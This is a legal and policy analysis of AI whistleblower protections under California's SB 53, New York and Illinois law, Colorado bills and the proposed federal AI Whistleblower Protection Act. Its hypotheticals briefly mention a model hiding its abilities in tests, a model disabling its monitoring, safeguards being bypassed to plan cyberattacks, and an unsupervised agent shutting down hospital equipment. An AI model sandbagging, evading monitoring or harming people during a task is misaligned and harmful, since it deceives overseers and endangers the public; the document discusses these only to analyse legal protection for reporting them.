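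SB 53 does not define "federal authority", so it is also unclear whether the term includes Congress. LawAI thinks it may exclude members of Congress, and Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, raises the same doubt. Both Sarbanes-Oxley and the AWPA list Congress separately from federal agencies, so a company could argue that California would have done the same if it had meant to include Congress. Section 1102.5 protects testimony to a public body that is holding an inquiry, which should include a congressional committee, but a private call to a senator's office is riskier.

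Luskin also asks whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It almost certainly means California's, because SB 53 requires the same official to report to the state legislature. The question makes little practical difference, since workers can also report to a federal authority, and the U.S. attorney general is surely one.

Covered employees can use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, and an older statute requires officials to keep callers' identities confidential during their initial review. LawAI's criticism that the outside channels lack any confidentiality requirement is therefore not quite right. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public-records law, but neither provision guarantees that a worker's name will stay secret throughout an investigation. Neither Section 1102.5 nor SB 53 expressly protects an employee who goes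 to the press.

### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymously reporting catastrophic dangers and violations of the transparency rules. The company must update the whistleblower monthly on its investigation and response, so it needs a way to reply without knowing who they are. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report. This meets part of what the signatories of the 2024 open letter asked for, but the process does not have to reach regulators or an independent organization.

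The company does not have to open the channel to other employees. If it does, LawAI expects Section 1102.5 to protect those who use the channel to report a violation, because the people who run it have authority to investigate. LawAI also warns that companies will often be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report, especially if few people have access to the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try. The law also does not prevent a company from putting its in-house lawyers in charge of the channel, although those lawyers owe their duty to the company rather than the whistleblower.

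Employees need only a "good faith" belief to use the internal channel, but they need "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. For example, a safety researcher who sincerely suspects that a model is hiding its abilities may use the channel even if her only evidence is a few strange test results. But if the company identifies and fires her, and a court finds that her suspicion was not reasonable, she has no claim under SB 53. This is a bad rule for an internal channel, which is most useful when people raise concerns before they have strong evidence. Protecting every good-faith report made through the channel would fix this.

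### What happens if the company retaliates

A covered employee can sue under SB 53 if the company retaliates against her. The burdens of proof are the same as in the trial of Trevor Murray's case against UBS, and LawAI notes that they also benefit employees who sue under Section 1102.5.

The worker can also ask a court for temporary relief while the case continues. Under FindLaw's text of the law, she needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the court must consider whether her treatment would discourage colleagues from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend an order granting relief. Temporary relief could help her more than money that arrives years later, particularly if she needs access to the company's systems to keep working on the problem she reported.

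SB 53 lets a successful plaintiff recover attorney's fees but doesn't mention back pay or damages. Luskin expects litigation over what else a worker can recover, whereas LawAI and Greenberg Traurig assume damages are available. Luskin also notes that SB 53, unlike the AWPA, would let a company enforce an arbitration agreement.

The maximum government penalty for retaliation under Section 1102.5 is $10,000 per employee for each violation. LawAI doubts this would deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The same company could face a $1 million fine for publishing its framework late.

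SB 53 expressly bars frontier developers from using contracts to block reports protected by SB 53 or Section 1102.5. This is useful because Section 1102.5 forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents protected reports, and a company could argue that a negotiated severance agreement is none of these. However, SB 53's contract rule too applies only to covered employees.

### How the bill narrowed before it became law

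State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had already tried to regulate frontier AI in 2024 with SB 1047. According to LegiPlex, that bill would have protected employees of developers and of their contractors and subcontractors if they reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. The following month, Wiener expanded SB 53 to include transparency rules based on those recommendations (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

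The July version of SB 53 was considerably broader than the final law:

| | July 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who could report a danger | The developer's employees and contractors, and outside organizations that help it assess or manage catastrophic risk | Covered employees |
| Casualties needed for a catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Cyberattacks | A model carries out or assists an attack | A model attacks with no meaningful human oversight |
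| Theft of model weights | Always a critical safety incident | An incident only if it causes harm |

Only the change to the casualty threshold helped whistleblowers. Many of the cuts came between September 2 and 5, less than a month before Newsom signed the bill, according to an SF Public Press investigation. The Assembly committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), explained that the bill had been narrowed to address opponents' concerns. It listed the removal of contractors as a major change but left out the restriction to covered employees, though the restriction may have taken the right to report a danger away from more people.

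The public still does not know who asked for that restriction. Wiener told SF Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people and organizations involved. His staff acknowledged discussions with TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. They also said Anthropic, which supported the bill, had provided "technical assistance".

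The clearest defense of the restriction came from Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. He told SF Public Press that protecting too many people might lead more of them to use the protections unfairly, and that the sponsors took seriously the companies' worries about trade secrets and bad publicity. The argument about secrets is not very convincing, because SB 53 protects reports only to officials and to people inside the company. The argument about numbers is stronger, but every employee can already report violations under Section 1102.5, and the restriction affects only reports of danger. LawAI defends the restriction better by arguing that the people responsible for safety incidents are often the best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed.

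Some of the bill's early supporters were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, argued that the broadest definition of a whistleblower always best protects both workers and the public. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy objected that employees would need a "crystal ball" to prove that a problem would cause enough damage to qualify. Her objection overstates the burden, because an employee needs reasonable cause rather than proof, but a nervous employee might well read the law the same way.

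More seriously, SF Public Press also wrongly reported that, apart from predictions of catastrophe, employees are protected only after a safety problem has caused injury or death. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but these categories help define who can report, not what they can report. A covered employee can report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt, and any employee can report at any time that a developer broke its framework or made a misleading statement.

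### The first year

The best-known accusation under SB 53 came from outside the companies. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following its own safety framework. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that it did not look ambiguous to him (Fortune (2026)). The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing state law.

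The reasonable-belief standard matters in disputes like this one. An OpenAI employee who read the framework as the Midas Project did could have reported the release to the attorney general under Section 1102.5. She would have kept her protection even if a court later accepted OpenAI's reading, as long as hers was reasonable. Vague frameworks make protection harder to establish, because they contain fewer clear promises that an employee could reasonably believe the company had broken.

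No retaliation lawsuit or fine under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026, and there is no official count of employees' reports. Starting January 1, 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual summary of anonymized and aggregated information about these reports. The summary may undercount AI whistleblowers because it only has to include reports that covered employees make under SB 53. The attorney general could leave out a report from anyone else who uses Section 1102.5 to disclose a violation.

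State officials have begun to revise the law. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued that California needed to make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). Newsom's recommendations, published the same month, also called for wider incident reporting and for independent safety testing (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). If California requires companies to report more incidents, employees will be able to blow the whistle when companies fail to report them.

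On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53's transparency rules. The attorney general's department is a co-sponsor. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, place outside evaluators in AI companies, and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, as a catastrophic risk.

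These changes would partly affect whistleblowers. The whistleblower section takes its definition of a frontier developer from the transparency rules, so a lower threshold would cover more employers, and employees could report violations of any new duties. But the section has its own definition of catastrophic risk. Unless the legislature also changes that definition, a covered employee could not report recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic danger in itself, even after the state had begun to treat it as one.

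## What do the laws of New York, Illinois and other states protect?

The general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois protect private-sector workers who report a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law. They therefore cover more than California's Section 1102.5, and neither has a casualty threshold like SB 53's. Both states have passed frontier AI laws that begin to apply on January 1, 2027 and will give workers more violations to report. Colorado considered a broad AI whistleblower law in 2025 but did not pass it, and in 2026 the state repealed its main AI statute before any of it had taken effect.

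### Danger clauses for every industry

The table compares New York's general whistleblower law, Labor Law section 740 (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*), with Illinois's *Whistleblower Act* (Illinois General Assembly). Illinois rewrote its act, and the changes took effect in January 2025.

| | New York section 740 | Illinois Whistleblower Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Current and former employees, and individual contractors who are not employers themselves | Anyone an employer permits to work, except independent contractors who meet a three-part test |
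| Covered laws | Federal, state and local laws and rules, executive orders, and court or agency rulings | State and federal laws, rules and regulations |
| Danger clause | "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" | "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety" |
| Required belief | Reasonable belief | Good-faith belief |
| Recipients outside the company | Any federal, state or local agency, law enforcement body, court or legislature, including individual legislators and their staff | Government and law enforcement agencies, courts, and public bodies holding an investigation or proceeding |
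| Recipients inside the company | A supervisor | A supervisor, principal officer or board member |
| Duty to tell the employer first | Yes, before most reports to a public body | None |

Suppose the engineer who found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon worked in New York City or Chicago. Her first memo would fit the danger clause in either state's law, even though no one had lied to shareholders or broken a rule when she wrote it. Her colleague in sales, whom a California company could have fired for the same report, would have the same protection.

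Both clauses also cover dangers that SB 53 leaves out. LawAI gives the example of a model that helps terrorists build conventional explosives, which SB 53 doesn't cover no matter how many people it might kill. Ben Gantt, a law student writing for the blog OnLabor, describes a chatbot that contributes to psychotic episodes in its users. An employee could reasonably call either one a substantial and specific danger to the public. Neither state's clause mentions national security, though the AWPA's does, so an employee who feared that a foreign government could steal a model would have to explain how the theft endangered people's health or safety.

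Like New York's law, the danger clause in the Illinois Whistleblower Act covers private companies, because the Act defines an employer to include any corporation, partnership or other entity with at least one employee in the state. FindLaw writes that Illinois whistleblower laws protect only people who work for state and local governments, but it is describing a different statute. Gantt writes that existing protections generally cover only reports of violations, which is true of Section 1102.5 but not of the New York and Illinois laws.

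New York's danger clause is fairly new, which may explain some of the confusion. For a report to be protected, the earlier text, reproduced in *Old Labor Law Section 740* by the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King, generally required a violation of law that also created a substantial and specific danger. The engineer's first memo would have failed that test because she had no violation to report. The current version, which took effect on January 26, 2022, according to the law firm Littler, lets a worker report either a violation or a danger.

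### What the worker has to believe and prove

The Illinois standard of belief is easier to meet than New York's. If a safety researcher suspects from a few strange test results that a model is hiding its abilities, good faith should be enough to protect her in Illinois, but in New York she would also have to show that her suspicion was reasonable.

Illinois may also make it easier to prove why the company fired her. An Illinois employer has a defense if it acted "solely" on grounds other than the report, which implies that the defense fails if the report was any part of the reason. New York's version omits "solely", and the state's ban applies to retaliation "because" of a report. Neither state uses the "contributing factor" wording of Sarbanes-Oxley.

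Workers in New York and Illinois can win reinstatement, lost pay and legal costs. New York also allows punitive damages for willful, malicious or wanton retaliation, but a court may order a worker to pay the company's legal fees if her case had no basis in law or fact. In Illinois, the company must also pay a worker who wins a $10,000 penalty, and the attorney general can sue on workers' behalf. Retaliation is also a misdemeanor there.

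Both laws are weaker on confidentiality agreements. New York's Section 740 does not forbid employers from writing contracts that bar reports. Illinois forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that stops employees from telling the government about a violation, but the ban does not cover reports of danger. A company there could therefore have a written policy against taking safety concerns to officials, even though it could not lawfully fire someone for ignoring the policy.

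### New York's duty to tell the employer first

Before a New York worker goes to a public body, she must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. If she skips this step, she can lose her protection even if her report is accurate. The rule has five exceptions:

- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety
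- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to destruction of evidence or other concealment
- the problem could reasonably be expected to endanger a child's welfare
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would result in physical harm to someone
- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem

Relying on the first exception in an AI emergency is risky, even though it seems to fit. It requires an actual imminent danger and, unlike three of the others, does not mention what the worker reasonably believes. An engineer who mistakenly thinks a model will cause harm within days might therefore have needed to tell her supervisor first.

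The last exception is probably the most useful to people who test models, because their supervisors usually see the results. If the engineer's supervisor read her findings and approved the release anyway, she could report directly to an agency.

It also matters which manager she tells. Section 740 defines a supervisor as someone who directs the employee's work or has managerial authority to correct the violation she is complaining about. If she reports a danger that breaks no law, there is no violation to correct, so a company could argue that only someone who directs her work counts as a supervisor. Illinois has a similar definition but avoids most of the problem by listing principal officers and board members separately.

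### Contractors and outside testers

New York protects individual contractors who carry out work "in furtherance of" the employer's business and who are not employers themselves. This should cover a freelance red-teamer whom an AI developer pays directly. Neither of California's laws would protect her unless she could show that she was really an employee.

Illinois law treats a tester as an employee unless the company can show that she is free from its control, that she works either outside its usual business or away from all its premises, and that she has an independently established trade. Testing models is part of a developer's usual business, so a tester who spends every day at a desk in the developer's office probably counts as an employee, while one who runs her own consultancy from home probably doesn't.

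Both laws may also fail to protect workers at an outside testing company who report an AI developer. The laws protect reports about an activity, policy or practice "of the employer", and the tester's employer is the testing company, which could argue that the report was about someone else's conduct. Section 1102.5 protects these workers better because it covers wrongdoing by third parties.

### New York's RAISE Act

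New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies to much the same companies as California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed to replace much of its text with language from SB 53, as the policy-tracking firm MultiState explains in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amendments became law on March 27, 2026, according to LegiPlex (2026), and the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

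New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly the same duties as SB 53, including the duty of large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Any employee who reasonably believes that their company has violated one of these duties can report it under section 740.

Under New York's law, companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, so a failure to report becomes a violation much sooner. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can also write rules, including additional reporting requirements for developers. Section 740 covers violations of rules as well as statutes, so the office could add to the list of covered violations without a vote in the legislature.

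The attorney general enforces most of the Act and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The new office can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement, which names the developer's owners and contacts.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section because the sponsors removed it before the bill passed. The section would have protected reports to the employer or the attorney general about a "substantial risk of critical harm", according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. MultiState reports that Bores's office thought New York's labor law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

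He was largely right. Section 740 has no casualty threshold, covers contractors and protects reports to many more recipients. But the deleted section would also have forbidden developers to *prevent* employees from reporting, and section 740 has no such ban. According to *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025), another New York bill, S1169, would ban waivers of whistleblower rights and require anonymous reporting channels. Adding a waiver ban to section 740 would be simpler and help workers in every industry.

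The new office must also set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. An employee who uses it is reporting to a state agency, so section 740 can protect her if she has first told her supervisor or fits an exception.

### Illinois Senate Bill 315

Illinois did put a whistleblower section in its AI law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The act imposes most of the same duties as the RAISE Act, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

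The attorney general enforces these duties, with the same maximum fines as in New York. The state's emergency management agency administers the Act and can impose daily fines for missing disclosure statements.

The duties to publish and follow a framework, and to undergo audits, begin on January 1, 2028. The whistleblower rules begin a year earlier, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer that ignores its own framework during 2027 will therefore not be breaking the Illinois duty to comply with it. But the ban on misleading statements about following a framework is not delayed until 2028, so an employee could probably report a company for falsely claiming to follow the framework it had published for California.

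Illinois's whistleblower section closely follows California's SB 53 and likewise protects only covered employees. It improves on SB 53 by also protecting these employees when they send warnings to the state's emergency management agency, which receives the companies' incident reports.

The section is weak on enforcement. It forbids retaliation but does not say that a worker can sue, and the Act states that nothing in it creates "a private right of action". Retaliation is also not among the breaches for which the attorney general can seek a fine. A covered employee who loses her job will therefore usually have to sue under the Whistleblower Act, whose protections Senate Bill 315 expressly preserves for all employees.

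For most reports this won't harm her, because the Whistleblower Act has a lower standard of belief and a broader danger clause. But Senate Bill 315 protects a report to another covered employee who has authority to investigate, while the Whistleblower Act requires someone more senior. If the engineer warned a colleague who investigates safety incidents but has no managerial authority, the company would break Senate Bill 315 by firing her for it, and she might have no statutory way to sue.

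The section will be more useful before a dispute begins. It bars frontier developers from making contracts that prevent covered employees from using either law, which fills part of the gap in the Whistleblower Act. Its rules on notices and anonymous internal channels match California's.

A drafting error in the Act could discourage employees from reporting. The Act exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but employees report under section 20, and section 30 is a general clause about other legal duties. A court would probably recognize the mistake, but an anxious employee would prefer not to rely on that. The legislature could fix the error by changing "Section 30" to "Section 20".

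The list of recipients also leaves out the auditors, as does the Great American AI Act draft. The Whistleblower Act may still protect employees who report to them, because it covers a report to a supervisor in an organization that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor makes the employer aware of it. A lead auditor who passed on an employee's concerns might qualify, though the legislature probably didn't have auditors in mind.

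### Reporting a breach of another state's law

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that California, New York and Illinois have together set a de facto national standard, because developers of frontier models will operate in all three. A company in San Francisco will have duties under each state's law, but its staff there will probably have to rely on California's whistleblower laws.

It is less clear whether they can report a breach of New York's or Illinois's rules. Section 1102.5 covers violations of a "state" statute without saying which state. New York's wording, "any duly enacted federal, state or local statute", seems broad enough to include other states' laws. The Illinois Whistleblower Act refers to "a State or federal law" and elsewhere uses "the State" to mean Illinois, so a company could argue that it excludes other states' laws. This matters less because the three AI laws are similar,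 so conduct that breaks one will often break the others.

### Colorado's failed bill and repealed law

Colorado's HB25-1212 would have protected workers at developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems that many AI products run on. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the bill as introduced covered reports that a developer was breaking a law on public safety or security, that its activities posed a substantial risk even if they broke no law, or that it had misled people about safety. Workers could have reported to the developer, the attorney general, or other appropriate state or federal authorities.

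The Colorado bill was broader than SB 53 in two ways. Its definition of a worker included independent contractors and corporate officers (Colorado General Assembly, 2025). A version that applied only to large developers also defined a risk to public safety as a risk that a model "could cause or materially enable death, bodily injury, or damage to property", so a substantial risk to one person could have been enough.

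The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill 7 to 3 in March 2025. The full House then postponed debate several times, and the bill died when the session ended. Poppy Alexander, a whistleblower lawyer who testified for it, traces the idea to the pandemic. She says Colorado protected workers who raised safety concerns then because ordinary rules could not keep up with the emergency. In Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can't Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025), she also warns lawmakers against using whistleblower protection as a substitute for regulating AI.

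Colorado's main AI statute, SB 24-205, passed in 2024 but never took effect. It would have required companies that develop or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care. On May 14, 2026, weeks before the law was to take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, though the firm noted that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it.

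ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the replacement drops the duty of care and annual impact assessments but keeps duties on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. An employee who suspected that her company was hiding its use of an automated tool might have a violation to report. The engineer with the biological-weapons memo would have no violation to report under this law, since her concern doesn't involve decisions about consumers. If a Colorado company fired her, she might have only an uncertain public-policy claim.

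### Bills that draw the lists differently

In Illinois, Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* proposes safety plans for large chatbot providers as well as frontier developers, along with whistleblower protections. The plans would have to address child protection, so an employee who saw her company ignore its own rules for young users would have a clear violation to report. Under the state's existing Whistleblower Act, she would need to connect the problem to some other law or argue that it posed a substantial and specific danger.

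In January 2025, the New Jersey State Assembly passed a resolution urging generative AI companies to voluntarily set up anonymous reporting channels and promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers, as Cortese and colleagues describe. Its requests closely resemble those in the 2024 open letter. The resolution is not binding, so a worker could not sue under it if their company ignored it.

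## Should a report of danger be protected when no law has been broken?

A law for AI workers should protect reports of serious danger even if nobody has broken a law. Legislatures write rules for AI more slowly than companies build it, so the people who test a new model may find a grave risk that no statute covers. The harder questions are how serious and how likely the danger must be, and whether the worker must also believe that her employer handled it badly.

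Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap with a hypothetical company whose new model beats every rival. A routine safety test shows that a user who bypasses the model's safeguards can have it plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to defeat and misrepresents the test results in public. If the company fired an employee for confidentially sending the real results to a government agency, she might have no legal remedy.

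Bullock and Arnold write that after a disaster, a prosecutor might be able to stretch one of the broader criminal laws to fit, but that it is highly uncertain whether the company has done anything illegal. California has since passed SB 53, but it may not help the employee. The law's ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and the company's own safety framework, and tens of millions of dollars in damage is far below the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk. Her best argument would be that the company had deceived investors or customers. If the company had released the model and said nothing about the tests, she might have no violation to report.

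The law can take years to catch up with a new technology. When the music-sharing service Napster started in 1999, its legality was unclear. By the time courts had decided, new services were using slightly different technology, which lower courts found lawful until the Supreme Court reversed them in 2005. During those six years, an employee who could report only violations would have had to guess whether such a service was breaking the law.

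Congress already protects some private-sector workers who report dangers. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) cites the law for railroad workers, which protects good-faith reports of a "hazardous safety or security condition". The U.S. Code's *Depository institution employee protection remedy* protects bank employees who report gross mismanagement or substantial and specific dangers, as well as violations of law.

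### What makes a danger "substantial and specific"

The AWPA takes the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the Whistleblower Protection Act, so judges would probably look to cases about federal employees to interpret it. A Senate committee gave two examples in 1978. An engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who says that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate is protected, but an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who complains that the agency isn't doing enough for the environment is not.

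Many real cases fall between these examples. Teresa Chambers was chief of the U.S. Park Police, which patrols federal parks and parkways around Washington. In late 2003 she told the *Washington Post* that her force had too little money and too few officers to keep the public safe, and the Interior Department dismissed her in July 2004. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, upheld the dismissal. It treated her remarks as disagreement with a policy, which it would protect only if no reasonable person could defend that policy.

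The Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008) rejected that test, which belongs to claims of gross mismanagement. Reasonable people may defend a policy that nevertheless endangers the public, and an employee can report the danger. The court told the board to consider:

- **Likelihood.** The law should not protect a report of harm that could occur only under "speculative or improbable conditions".
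- **Timing.** Harm that is likely soon counts for much more than harm in the distant future.
- **Nature of the harm.** The potential consequences determine whether the danger is substantial. Likelihood and timing help determine whether it is specific.

When the case returned to the Federal Circuit two years later, *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) held that the law protected Chambers's statement that accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. Accidents are a serious harm, these had already happened, and she had identified the cause. Her expertise in public safety also made her belief more reasonable. But the law did not protect her disclosure that she had requested $8 million more for the next year, because a budget figure does not describe a danger. The court sent the case back to the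 board to decide whether the remaining charges justified dismissing her.

Even the established wording leaves workers with considerable uncertainty. The two members of the board disagreed about Chambers's parkway statement, and the court didn't settle the point until almost six years after her dismissal.

A worker's report of danger can be protected before anyone is hurt. The Federal Circuit cited an earlier case in which a designer of body armor warned that real landmines were far more powerful than the ones the Army had told him to design for. In another case, an employee objected to a plan to put people without the right experience in charge of safety during the transport of nuclear weapons. Her detailed allegations were enough to get her a hearing, though nothing had gone wrong yet.

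These cases should help the engineer with the biological-weapons memo. Her company might argue that the model is harmless unless a criminal misuses it, but the danger to the soldiers also depended on what an enemy would do. She can describe a particular capability, the tests that revealed it and a release that has already happened.

The standard works less well for extreme but unlikely risks. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people is worse, on average, than 500 certain deaths, but a judge might dismiss it as improbable. The reactor example suggests that severity can make up for low probability, since a reactor with poor cooling might run for years without an accident. An AI law could remove the doubt by requiring courts to weigh a harm's likelihood together with its severity.

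### How SB 53's threshold changes the result

Suppose a frontier developer in California has built an AI agent that runs hospital computer networks without supervision. In 2 of 1,000 test runs, the agent breaks into a system and shuts down medical equipment. Staff estimate that each shutdown in a real hospital would kill or seriously injure 4 people and cost $3 million. Hospitals plan to run the agent 5,000 times in the first month, so staff should expect about 10 shutdowns, which would kill or seriously injure 40 people and cost $30 million. Assume releasing the agent would break no law and no promise in the company's safety framework.

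This would very probably be a substantial and specific danger under the federal standard, because the harm is grave and likely to occur within a month, and the staff can explain how it would happen. The employee would need only a reasonable belief in the danger, even if the company argued that the tests were unrealistic. The Federal Circuit judges whether a belief is reasonable by what "a disinterested observer" could conclude from the facts the employee knew or could readily find out.

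SB 53 would not protect even a covered employee who reported this danger. An unsupervised cyberattack is among the harms the law lists, but 40 people and $30 million are below its thresholds of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. Wider use of the agent would not change this, because SB 53 counts only the harm from a single incident. If hospitals ran the agent 50,000 times a month, the expected toll would be 400 people, but each shutdown would hurt only four.

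LawAI objects that the law treats a risk of 49 deaths as too small to report to the government. It calls the threshold unprecedented and notes that New York's law covers significant harm to even one person. LawAI also worries that people will be less likely to report because harm from a new technology is hard to predict. The reasonable-cause standard protects an employee who reasonably but wrongly estimates 60 casualties, but it does not protect one who correctly estimates 40.

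A high threshold makes more sense for SB 53's transparency rules than for its ban on retaliation. Companies have to spend time and money assessing catastrophic risks, and a numerical threshold defines which risks they have to assess. The ban places almost no burden on a company unless it wants to punish someone, so there is much less reason to limit it to the worst disasters. The California Legislature could remove this limit by deleting "resulting from a catastrophic risk" from the danger clause. Covered employees would then be protected when they report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety".

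### The dispute over "failure to appropriately respond"

The AWPA has no casualty threshold, but its danger clause covers only a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete those words, which they say are unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, and they expect companies to cite any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defense.

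The U.S. Senate text protects reports of conduct that a worker "reasonably believes constitutes" an AI violation, and failure to respond to the danger is part of the definition of an AI violation. She therefore would not have to prove that the danger existed or that the company failed to respond, as long as she reasonably believed both. If the company had quietly fixed the problem the day before she reported it, she would still be protected as long as she could reasonably think it hadn't. A cosmetic response would also be a weak defense if a reasonable person in her position would have recognized it as cosmetic.

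But reasonable belief does not help an engineer who reports a danger before the company has had time to respond. She would be safer waiting until the company mishandled it, even though early warnings benefit companies and the public. A court might read the clause broadly enough to protect her. The Federal Circuit has protected federal employees who report violations of law they reasonably believe are imminent, and the same reasoning could cover a report that a company is about to ignore a danger. She would still need some evidence that the company was about to ignore it.

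Employees also often don't know what their company is doing about a risk. The test of reasonable belief includes facts a worker could readily find out, so a company could argue that she should have asked the security team before going to an agency. But asking might reveal that she was thinking of reporting.

The word "appropriately" could also bring back the test that the Federal Circuit rejected in Chambers's case. A company could argue that its response was appropriate if reasonable managers might have chosen it. If a court agreed, a worker would again be unprotected whenever the decision was debatable.

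The best argument for the phrase is that every advanced model carries some danger, and a company that manages it well has done nothing to deserve a report. But an unnecessary report does little harm, because the official who reads it learns that the company has the problem under control. Even without the phrase, vague complaints would not be protected, because the danger must be substantial and specific.

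Gitau and colleagues are therefore right that Congress should delete the phrase, but the bill would need other small changes. It protects reports about "conduct" and refers to people with authority to stop "the misconduct". If a model develops a dangerous ability that nobody intended, a company could argue that there was no misconduct to report.

### Speculative reports and the burden on workers

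The technology trade group Chamber of Progress opposed an earlier draft of SB 53, partly because it considered the definition of catastrophic risk vague and too dependent on whistleblowers' subjective judgment. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the group feared that companies could face liability or investigation over what a model might enable rather than what it had done. The same objection applies to any clause that protects reports of danger.

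This objection works better against regulating hypothetical risks than against protecting people who report them. A whistleblower law makes a company liable for retaliating against the person who reports a danger, not for the danger itself. A mistaken report could lead to an investigation that would take up the company's time and money, but the reasonable-belief standard excludes reports based only on a worker's suspicions. Bullock and Arnold accept that the AWPA would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. A general warning that AI may one day escape human control would probably not be protected, but a report that a particular model had disabled its monitoring in tests would have a much better chance of protection.

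In Bloomberg Tax, Poppy Alexander warns against using whistleblowers as a substitute for regulation. She calls it unfair, and potentially dangerous, to expect individuals to restrain an industry that has attracted more than $100 billion in investment.

Her point is strongest when a company has broken no law, because the agency that receives the report may be unable to act on it. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An engineer could therefore damage her career by sending a warning that leads to no action.

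That is a reason to give an agency the staff and powers to act on her report, not to let her company fire her. Bullock and Arnold recommend a designated office or hotline, with procedures for handling reports securely and passing them to the right officials. Even without new powers over companies, such an office could warn likely victims or show legislators where the law has a gap. It would need a budget. California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year for its work on SB 53.

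### Trade secrets and the "lawful act" requirement

The most convincing reports of danger usually include test results, which may be trade secrets. Federal law (*18 U.S.C. § 1833*) grants immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence, but only to report a "suspected violation of law", so it does not protect warnings of danger when no violation is suspected.

The same limit applies when a worker shows the test results to her own lawyer to ask whether she can report them, but it does not apply to documents filed in court under seal. A fired worker could therefore have clearer immunity for putting the results in a sealed complaint than for sending them to an agency in time to prevent the harm.

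A worker could argue persuasively that disclosing trade secrets without immunity can still be the "lawful act" that the AWPA requires. The bill lists regulators and law enforcement agencies as protected recipients for reports of danger, so Congress must have meant workers to give them the evidence. On this view, "lawful" excludes acts such as breaking into a colleague's files. Section 1833 makes a similar distinction, since it does not excuse "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means".

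She might also argue that a failure to respond to a danger is a "violation of law", because the AWPA would call it an "AI violation". That argument is less convincing, because the bill would protect people who report AI violations but would not make it illegal to commit one.

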